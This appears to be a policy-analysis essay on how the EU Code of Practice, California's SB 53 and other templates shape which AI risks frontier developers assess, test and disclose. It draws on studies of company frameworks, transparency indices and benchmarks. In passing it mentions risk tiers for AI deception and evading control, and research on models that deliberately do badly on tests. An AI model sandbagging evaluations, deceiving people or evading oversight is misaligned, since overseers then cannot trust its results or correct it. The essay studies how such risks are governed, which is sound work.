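METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), last updated on 13 August, is a sample written for a hypothetical developer. METR drew it mainly from the Code and put it on its website for anyone to copy. It reads like a company's response to the Code, using "we" throughout and committing its supposed publisher to tests, safeguards and reports. It indicates what a group of specialists could write under the Code's headings, but it isn't evidence of what companies do.

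For cyber offence, METR proposed a threshold at which a model can solve half the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. For CBRN risks, it proposed a threshold at which a model gives expert-level guidance that makes a non-expert much more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. For harmful manipulation, it left the risk tier unspecified and noted that someone should define a measurable one.

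In November 2025 METR revised the sample to cover California's SB 53 as well, adding a key that shows which clauses come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. It added a second cyber threshold, at 40 hours of expert work, and raised the threshold for automated AI research from eight hours to 40, but left the manipulation threshold blank. It also added a disclaimer that METR did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels or represented what METR would recommend if there were no regulation.

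OpenAI's lack of a threshold for manipulation looks less like evasion because METR's specialists, who had no compliance costs to avoid, didn't produce one either. But METR did suggest safeguards that need no threshold. Developers could avoid training a model to influence users' opinions covertly, publish the standing instructions they give it, and work with social media platforms that use it. In November METR added monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. OpenAI mentioned only monitoring in its public passage on manipulation, so it could have written more without waiting for research to establish a threshold.

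### One document for the law and another for the company

OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework alongside the new document. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said that the new one applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. Anthropic had made the same split in December 2025, saying that it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it believed best practice should be.

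The table compares each pair. The entries for Anthropic are based on the company's own descriptions and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Company | Mainly in the compliance document | Mainly in the voluntary document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Harmful manipulation; tiers for deception and evading control; incident reports to governments; legal entities responsible for compliance; yearly assessment, with a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code | Halting development at critical capability; research on risks without thresholds, such as models that deliberately do badly on tests; conditions for relaxing safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them |
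| Anthropic | Cyber offence; nuclear and radiological threats; harmful manipulation | Thresholds for automated research; recommendations for the whole industry; a roadmap of safety projects; risk reports and their external review |

Companies have sensible reasons for having two documents. SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. The laws apply to models above a certain amount of computing power, and OpenAI wants the option of covering others. A voluntary policy is also easier to change. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

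The voluntary documents are in some ways more demanding than the compliance framework. Anthropic's roadmap sets goals for specific projects, and in April the company reported that it had met two of them by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The descriptions of the compliance framework mention nothing comparable.

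However, the split affects which promises the law protects. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which makes continued development depend on whether OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's firmer promise, to halt development at critical capability, is in the other document, so on a plain reading OpenAI could abandon it without breaking this part of the law. SB 53 therefore protects only the commitments that companies put in their compliance documents, although Anthropic argued when endorsing the law that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments.

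*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a team member at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one document and calls the separate frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary. A single document gives every promise the same legal status, but it might also lead a cautious company to promise less.

Differences between the two documents do not prove decoupling. OpenAI uses nearly the same thresholds in both for cyber and biological risks, so the split looks like a reasonable division of labour. Manipulation is the doubtful case, because OpenAI lists it for regulators but sets no threshold or specific test for it. However, OpenAI says so openly, whereas a company that only wanted to look compliant could have written a vague threshold and let readers assume it tested for manipulation.

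Anthropic's documents are clearer evidence that the Code affects wording. In December 2025, Anthropic announced its compliance framework in a post about California's SB 53 and listed cyber, CBRN, sabotage and loss-of-control risks. By July 2026, it was describing the same framework as also covering harmful manipulation. The December post may have left manipulation out because California doesn't require it. Anthropic's voluntary policy doesn't list a threshold for manipulation either, so the company seems to include it only where the EU requires it.

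The voluntary policy has also become narrower. In METR's December 2025 list, Anthropic's policy, then at version 2.2, covered all CBRN weapons and cyber operations. By July 2026, its thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic may have dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber risks because the compliance framework covered them, in which case the two documents simply divide the topics between them. It may equally have decided that these risks mattered less. If so, the law has kept them in Anthropic's documents after the company lowered their priority.

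### Thresholds that companies had first

Capability thresholds mostly moved from company policies into government templates. METR proposed policies based on such thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first in September of that year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

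In May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind (2024) said its first framework followed the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling. The British government had used that name in its 2023 request to describe an idea that METR and Anthropic had already put into practice. The Seoul commitments, the EU Code and SB 53 then all included thresholds, and SB 53 explicitly allows "multiple-tiered thresholds".

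GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic likewise said that SB 53 formalised what responsible companies already did voluntarily. Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as a model for the law, but the dates support its account on thresholds. They also show that the idea came partly from outside industry, and OpenAI still credits METR in the Frontier Governance Framework. Outside researchers persuaded companies and governments to adopt the same structure, which partly explains why company policies resemble official templates.

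Governments did more than copy. The Code's demand for measurable tiers is not a formality, as the blank under manipulation in METR's sample shows.

Companies may have supplied the risk categories as well. In December 2023, OpenAI listed cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The EU's July 2025 list is close to this, with cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, though autonomy and loss of control are not quite the same. Three of the four categories also resemble test topics in the White House commitments, and researchers were discussing all four dangers at the time, so the EU may not have taken its categories from OpenAI.

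When the EU made manipulation a compulsory risk category, one leading company had already adopted the category voluntarily and then dropped it. A list based on company practice can therefore keep a concern in place after companies lose interest in it.

### The list Anthropic wants next

In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal for legislation, written mainly for the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026). The legislation would cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three. Anthropic chose these because it considers the harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

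The proposal replaces manipulation, one of the EU's four categories, with automated research. It also narrows CBRN to biological weapons, although it keeps a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. Anthropic's list is close to the thresholds in its own voluntary policy, which has included automated research since before the Code. If Congress adopted the list, a category from Anthropic's policy would become a legal heading for its competitors.

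The choice of categories would matter more than in any existing American template. Developers would have to test for each of the four, publish the results and issue a risk report at least every six months, and independent evaluators would assess the same four. Under one of Anthropic's enforcement options, a government agency could seek to stop a company from releasing further models if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four categories. Manipulation is not one of them, so developers would get no credit under this law for even excellent work on it and would face no questions if they did none.

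Anthropic expects that the set of risks may need to change as AI develops. But the yearly review it recommends covers only the criteria that determine which developers the law applies to, much like the reviews California's SB 53 already requires.

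## Which risks company documents cover and which they leave out

A short government list would matter less if companies looked for other risks on their own, but their published policies contain few signs that they do. The templates can't fully explain these omissions, because large companies outside the AI industry also leave out several of the risks that experts fear most, and most of those companies don't fill out any AI safety template.

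### Two to four risks per company

The most detailed check on company policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some criteria concern which risks a company covers, why it chose them and how it looks for new ones.

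Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, typically some combination of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Only Google DeepMind covers all four.

The Seoul commitments let companies choose which severe risks to cover, so a list in that template can't explain why they chose so few. They may have copied each other or listened to the same researchers. Experts outside the companies have narrowed their focus too. The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a United Nations panel was to consider the broader ones.

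A frontier safety framework isn't meant to cover every risk. Google DeepMind intends its framework to complement Google's other policies on responsible AI, so a risk missing from one document may appear in another. Companies seldom explain their omissions, so it can be hard to tell whether a company handles a missing risk elsewhere or ignores it. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10 percent for explaining what they left out. (SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.) OpenAI and Meta published their criteria for including a risk, but didn't explain which criteria the excluded risks had failed.

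Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it left out radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous, self-replicating AI because studies of these dangers were limited in their "methodological maturity". Anthropic gave a similar reason for excluding persuasion from the 2025 version of its policy, describing the capability as "not yet sufficiently understood" in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute. Both reasons are honest but somewhat circular. If every developer waits for better evidence before it studies a risk, the evidence will have to come from people with much less access to the models.

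None of the 12 companies scored above 10 percent for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a search designed to find them. Scores were a little better for processes for spotting new risks after a model's release. Meta and Cohere got 50 percent, while nine companies got 10 percent or less. Meta also explained how it could add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments, but its process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, by which time the model may already be dangerous.

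The Future of Life Institute read some of the same documents more generously. It credited Google DeepMind with a promise to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas, and Meta with holding workshops where experts suggest new catastrophic outcomes. The disagreement is mostly about how specific a promise has to be. Google DeepMind's promise doesn't specify a method or date, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken it.

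SaferAI scored only the commitments in companies' frameworks, so it didn't count the open-ended red teaming that Anthropic described in 2022. It also could not tell whether Anthropic still did such work. A company can also get credit for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

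Several companies have revised their policies since SaferAI assessed them. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the much-changed version 3, and chose it over the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for regulators. The scores therefore mainly describe what companies promised voluntarily, and can't show whether the EU Code and SB 53 have since led any company to consider more risks.

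### What 200 large companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?*, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in October 2026, covers a much broader group. The researchers took the world's 100 largest companies by stock market value and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find statements about any of 24 AI risks. People then checked every classification. A company got credit for any public statement that recognised a risk, even if the statement described no response.

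Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. For the rest, the researchers compared the risks that companies mentioned with ratings from 272 experts, who had judged how severe the harm from each risk would be between 2025 and 2030 if organisations took no further AI-specific measures. The table shows 11 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Among the five rated most severe? | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
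|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | No | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | No | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | No | 25% | 10.6% |
| False information | Yes | 16% | 8.8% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use, including emotional dependence | No | 6% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-proliferation | Yes | 4% | 0.4% |
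| Misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values | No | 2% | 0.2% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning races that sacrifice safety | Yes | 0% | 0.9% |
| Power centralisation among those who control advanced AI | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The researchers found no correlation between the severity of a risk and the share of companies that acknowledged it. Spearman's rho, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.16. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few risks to rank, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. Companies might mention severe risks slightly more often or moderately less often, but the data rule out a strong match between the risks they mention and those experts consider severe.

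Weapons and cyberattacks are the main exception, but that category is broad enough to include both a bank's warning to shareholders about AI-written malware and a developer's concern about engineered viruses.

Most of the 200 companies are banks, manufacturers, drug makers and other businesses that no government has asked to fill in an AI safety template. They still omit power centralisation and competitive dynamics almost completely, so the templates can't be the only cause. The researchers suggest that companies left to choose will report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that harm everyone else.

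Their other results fit that explanation fairly well. Experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a five-point scale. Among the 100 largest companies, a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point. Even so, companies in "extremely vulnerable" sectors did not acknowledge the risk in 77 percent of cases. The experts also rated how much responsibility developers, deployers and others had for addressing each risk, but those ratings had no apparent relationship with which risks companies acknowledged.

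These companies do follow other templates, though. An annual report is written for investors, and in many countries the law sets much of its content. It is easier to explain to shareholders how a data leak might hurt profits than why they should worry that their company will become too powerful. Templates unrelated to AI safety may therefore have narrowed what companies write about AI. The study can't test this, because every company in it had to publish an annual report.

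Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85 percent) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and two (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment. If the newest templates determined what developers write, more developers would probably have acknowledged misalignment than discrimination. The EU Code and SB 53 both list loss of control, which is closely related to misalignment, while discrimination appears only as an example in the Code's appendix. The researchers gathered the documents in January and February 2026, about six months after the Code came out.

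This comparison is limited in several ways. Laws against discrimination are much older than the Code, so companies already had a reason to write about discrimination. Some of the 13, such as Alibaba, have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a safety framework. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not publicly traded, and OpenAI and Anthropic have written at length about losing control of AI. The figures describe large public technology companies and would probably be different for the developers that governments mainly had in mind when they wrote the new rules.

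### What developers disclose, by topic

OpenAI and Anthropic do appear in the work of Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. For each indicator, a company got a point if it disclosed enough information. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. The average scores varied greatly by topic:

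| Topic | Average score | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for customers who build on the model | 75% | Seven companies got every point |
| Acceptable use | 69% | All 13 listed forbidden uses |
| Release | 69% | All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes |
| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve published test results |
| Risks | 32% | Four tested for risks before release and published the results on release |
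| Impact, including who uses the model | 29% | IBM and Writer scored 86%; four companies scored zero |
| Usage data | 25% | None gave detailed figures on how much people used the model |
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight scored zero |

All six main government templates cover risk assessment or testing, yet companies were much more open about their terms of use than about these topics. Wan and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Terms of use help a company defend itself in court, and capability scores help it sell the model, but publishing a model's risks could invite lawsuits. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports from interviews that developers often give low priority to disclosing information like data sources and content moderation labour unless it helps them sell a product or satisfy a regulator.

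Nine of the 13 companies published a list of the risks they had considered. Outsiders can use these lists to design their own tests, but Wan and colleagues caution that the lists may be narrower than those that researchers, policymakers or civil society groups would draw up. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

Work on one risk can also make another worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy. In the multitask model, tasks competed because they needed the same staff or money. A company could solve that by hiring more people, but more staff won't necessarily help if the conflict lies in the AI model itself.

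### The index as a template

The transparency index is a kind of questionnaire, although no government issues it. Its history gives some of the best evidence that asking a specific question can change what companies disclose. By the end of 2024, most signatories of the White House commitments had published nothing about how they protected model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft. The two groups overlap only partly, but Wan and colleagues say the index led some companies to make new disclosures. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

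None of this shows that a company improved its security. Describing existing locks on a form is much cheaper than fitting new ones.

The effect on disclosure can also fade. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but seven did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to about 41 out of 100, though this exaggerates the decline because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made others stricter and assessed several secretive companies for the first time. The new indicators can't fully explain Meta's 29-point drop, since Amazon lost only two points under the same ones.

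Companies that signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mainly on topics such as usage policies. The Code may not have caused the difference, because companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before the final text existed, and had only a short period in August and September to revise them. More open companies may have been more willing to sign.

### What happens after release

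For harms that appear only when people use a model, the best public survey is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include large AI developers. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 providers inform the public about the effects of their models. The providers include Microsoft, Cohere and Stability AI but not xAI (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

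The report measures progress on four practices: sharing information about usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and misuse, and sharing user feedback. The leading providers made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the rest. Other providers lagged, especially in reporting incidents. (The summary rates their progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.)

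Much of the public information covers how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Partnership on AI found that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers had warned of risks to entry-level workers but had published no research on worker abuse or on how companies source the labour behind AI. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security flaws than about broader safety concerns.

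Child sexual abuse material is one of the few kinds of misuse on which providers publish reports, and the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. American law separately requires online services to report such material when they find it, which may be why the companies have figures to publish. This pattern fits the idea that companies report what the law makes them count, but it fits equally well with companies and lawmakers both regarding this material as exceptionally serious.

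Companies can cover a subject well even when government templates have no heading for it, as they have with usage information. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in reporting usage because it analysed a million conversations with its Claude models and published research on the economic tasks that people use them for. Anthropic had begun publishing this work well before companies promised, in New Delhi in February 2026, to study how people use AI. Companies also have a commercial reason to study how customers use their products, but not to count the people those products have harmed.

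Partnership on AI observes that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly call for companies to disclose information privately. Public documents may therefore become a poorer guide to which risks companies cover. Even if a future EU summary omits chatbot addiction, the full report to the AI Office may discuss it at length.

### Requiring companies to look further

Governments and standards bodies know that lists leave things out. The most ambitious attempt to deal with this is in the EU Code, whose full text is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Besides assessing the four specified systemic risks, a signatory has to search for others:

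1. It compiles a list of possible systemic risks from the types in the appendix. It also considers what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what it has access to, along with evidence that doesn't come from the model itself.
2. It decides which of these are systemic risks of its model, and writes scenarios for each.
3. It tests the model, partly through open-ended exploration meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.
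4. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the identification of risks.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a provider must repeat the cycle until every identified risk is acceptable. Monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents can also trigger a new assessment. The law firm BCLP describes the appendix as non-exhaustive, so a company can't dismiss a harm just because it isn't among the examples. Signatories must also log how and why they change their frameworks. SaferAI had complained that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise without such explanations.

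One weakness of the duty is that signatories decide which further risks count as systemic. Another is that open-ended testing happens when a company analyses risks it has already identified, so a team may explore a model's hacking skills freely without ever asking how the model affects lonely teenagers.

A regulator could challenge an incomplete list, but only if someone there noticed what was missing. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter worried about this. In July 2025 they praised the AI Office's staff but said nobody had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They asked for a foresight unit to do this and for regular reviews of the chapter, for instance every two years.

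Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models and works with many small developers, commented on the Code's first draft in December 2024. Its comment, *EU AI Act*, warned that if developers put significant effort into the draft's risk categories, risks with stronger recent evidence would probably "go under-resourced". This was only a prediction, and the final Code differs from that draft.

There is little evidence yet on whether the duty works. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the obligations have applied since August 2025, but enforcement began only in August 2026. OpenAI's public summary of its framework under the Code, published in May 2026, covers only the four specified risks. That is discouraging, though OpenAI may have examined other risks and concluded that they weren't systemic, or described them only to the AI Office.

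SaferAI's scores offer a rough baseline, although some of the frameworks it assessed came out after the Code. The Code would deserve some of the credit if SaferAI found real search processes in the signatories' later frameworks, after finding almost none before, but saw no improvement from Meta, which refused to sign.

### Requiring reasons for omissions

A second way to deal with omissions is to make companies explain them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, lists controls such as policies and procedures. According to *Unmitigated?*, an organisation that follows the standard must write a statement that covers every control and justifies including or excluding each one. On the first Hiroshima questionnaire, by contrast, a company could mark a question "not applicable" without giving a reason.

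Having to give a reason makes it harder for a company to stay silent. An auditor or a worried employee can read the reason and disagree with it, and a manager who can't think of a good one may decide that doing the work is easier. But the standard requires reasons about controls, which are practices rather than risks. A company could justify its position on every control without ever considering whether its products concentrate power. A template that required reasons for excluding risks would need a list of risks, and companies could still omit anything missing from that list without explanation.

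Companies' reasons for leaving out risks could also become routine. Cohere's explanation for leaving out autonomous AI would satisfy a rule that only required a justification, although SaferAI scored that explanation at 10 percent at most. A useful rule would also require a company with published criteria, such as OpenAI, to state which criterion each excluded risk failed to meet.

*Unmitigated?* recommends reporting against a specified set of controls and the risks each one addresses. It describes the AI management standard but doesn't test whether organisations that follow it cover more risks than others. That would be difficult to test, because organisations that voluntarily adopt such a standard probably already take risk more seriously.

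The researchers also found that version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire has no question about which AI risks a company is exposed to, or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore submit a report without naming any risk it faces. The questionnaire does include detailed questions about risk management and an invitation to describe contexts in which a company's systems could pose intolerable risks.

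### Giving different companies different lists

The researchers behind *Unmitigated?* propose a third device, a list in three tiers:

| Tier | Who reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | All large companies | AI-enabled cyber threats |
| Sector | Companies in a sector that is vulnerable to the risk | Fraud, for banks |
| Role | Companies whose place in the AI industry makes them responsible for the risk | Risks from interacting AI systems, for companies that deploy AI |

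A large bank that deploys AI would report on all three examples. Under the scheme, it would not have to write about training data it has never seen. Having to do so was a common complaint about the first Hiroshima questionnaire. The scheme would also cover risks that a single list for all companies might omit because they matter to only one sector. The researchers would use the expert survey to decide which companies belong in the second and third tiers.

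Nobody has tried this for AI. The researchers borrowed the idea partly from climate reporting, where requirements already differ by sector. Their data give the sector tier modest support, because companies already acknowledge more of the risks their sectors are vulnerable to, and a rule could build on that habit. No such habit exists for the role tier, so a rule would have to create one.

Under the proposal, a risk would enter the common core if many companies are exposed to it, and the other tiers if a sector is vulnerable to it or a role carries responsibility for it. Severity alone would not put a risk in any tier, even though the study found that companies ignore some of the most severe ones. Power centralisation could still be included in the role tier, because the experts assigned general-purpose developers some of the highest responsibility for AI risks overall. But whoever drew up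 the tiers would have to decide to put it there, probably over the objections of the companies concerned.

The tiers would also need regular revision. The experts judged harms up to 2030 using what they knew in 2025. If a new kind of harm appeared in 2027, no company would have to report on it until somebody surveyed the experts again and changed the list.

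## Where safety work itself has gone

A company can leave a risk out of its published policy and still pay people to work on it. The best evidence of displacement would be annual accounts of each company's spending on each risk, but no such public accounts exist. Researchers have had to rely mainly on counts of papers, reported tests and benchmark questions instead.

### Money and computing power

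The closest thing to a figure for safety spending concerns computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a lab that uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent to make models more capable and 5 percent to make them safer. The 5 percent is hypothetical. Gan also cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure combines safety research with the development of new models.

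According to Gan, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand for it has historically exceeded supply. If so, a new test for a listed risk uses chips that another team wanted, and two safety projects could compete for them even if they need completely different staff.

Even with better accounts, someone would still have to decide what counts as safety. Training models on human ratings of their answers began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more useful, so a company could record the same project as either safety work or product improvement.

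Without spending figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes more about biological weapons hired more biologists or moved them from other work. So nobody can estimate how much effort templates have displaced, or say with confidence that they have displaced any.

### What company researchers publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Ten were about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. None dealt with controlling an untrustworthy model or with safety when several AI systems interact.

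Governments ask about risk assessment or testing in all six main templates, but only about one paper in nine was on safety evaluations. The earliest template, the White House commitments, came out more than halfway through the period, so the count mostly reflects what companies did before any of the templates existed.

Delaney and colleagues explained the pattern by three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback serves reputation and usefulness, since it makes a chatbot less likely to insult a customer and more helpful. Their example of regulation was rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable, which might encourage interpretability research even though the rules don't mention catastrophes. They expected companies to stay uninterested in multi-agent safety, in systems that are safe by design, and in deliberately building misbehaving models to study.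 The review excluded work on systems already in use, so it doesn't cover chatbots' effects on their users.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI. The papers came from five companies and six American universities and were dated January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

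A separate keyword search covered medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and other areas where deployed systems might do serious harm. It matched 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. After adjusting for shared authorship, only six company papers dealt with behavioural issues such as persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots.

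The 4 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because it is a share of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Universities don't fill in frontier safety templates, yet they neglected these areas almost as much as the companies did. Academics may have followed the companies' agenda, as *Brainrot* suggests, but they can hardly have been following the EU Code, which came later. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk for the neglect.

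They also noticed that several institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. The company may have published less partly to keep findings from competitors. If companies are more secretive about some subjects than others, paper counts will make it look as though their priorities have changed when they haven't.

Topic shares are also weak evidence, as the worked example of the multitask model showed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 percent. These figures describe the whole research field, and the early years contain few papers. The number of safety papers at the leading conferences that *Brainrot* examined rose from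 about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. If a field triples while a topic's share falls from 56 to 33 percent, the number of papers on that topic still rises by more than three-quarters.

Little of the growth in research went to cognitive and mental health. *Brainrot* found ten papers on these subjects among roughly 18,000 in 2025, and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. Displacement cannot explain this shortage, because there was hardly any earlier work to displace. It also cannot explain why OpenAI rarely used the word "ethics." *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted terms in 424 of the company's web articles and 180 of its publications and found that the word was marginal from 2015 to 2025, including the eight years before the White House commitments.

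### Tests for bias and environmental cost

If templates had displaced work on harms they don't list, published tests for those harms should have become rarer or less detailed after 2023. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* has the best data on this. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators.

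Independent evaluations averaged 2.64, against 0.77 for the developers' own. The researchers conclude that developers' reporting has declined, especially on bias and the environment. Their quarterly averages are bumpier than that:

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| April–June 2023 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
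| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

The average score for environmental reporting had already fallen by two-thirds by mid-2023, before the White House announced its commitments in July, so something else must have started the decline. Those commitments included bias as a topic for testing, but its score was still low a year later. It recovered in the same quarter that the EU published a Code that mentions discrimination only as an example. Neither score moved as it would if companies simply reported on whatever governments listed. The mix of companies also changes from quarter to quarter, so a few careful or careless developers can change an average substantially.

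The researchers interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that given the political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing. Violent, hateful and otherwise sensitive content received more attention because it could embarrass a company and was easier to measure. One interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if the evaluations help adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". This is direct testimony that legal requirements affect testing, but it comes from one person, who also gave two commercial reasons.

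The study can't show where testing effort went instead. It excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because they covered subjects outside its scope, like biosecurity. Developers may also run tests they don't publish. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, gives the same caveat about its audit of 14 image and video generators. Of the systems with a public model card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and some other popular systems had no card.

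### Public benchmarks and the EU's four risks

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, match the EU Code. They had a language model label each of 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the Code mentions. The labels agreed well with experts' classifications of a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then grouped the labels under the four specified systemic risks, using their own judgement because the Code doesn't say which label belongs to which risk.

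| Risk | Questions assigned | Share of all questions | Questions about the dangerous capability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

Nearly all the questions under manipulation, which appears to be the best-tested of the four, concern hallucination (making things up) or social bias. The researchers counted a wrong answer in an ordinary knowledge quiz as a sign of hallucination. Questions about manipulation itself make up 0.3 percent of the total. Most of the questions under loss of control come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories.

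The benchmarks are also a poor guide to a company's most serious tests. Prandi and colleagues chose them partly because developers often cite them, but left out SecureBio, a biology test, even though their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use it. Companies also test for dangerous capabilities privately, with experts who may spend days on one scenario, and a count of benchmark questions doesn't include this work.

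Five of the six benchmarks date from 2022 or earlier, so the EU Code can't have influenced them, and they can serve as a baseline. If the Code steers testing, benchmarks released in the next few years should contain far more questions about cyberattacks and loss of control, unless companies decide such questions are too dangerous to publish.

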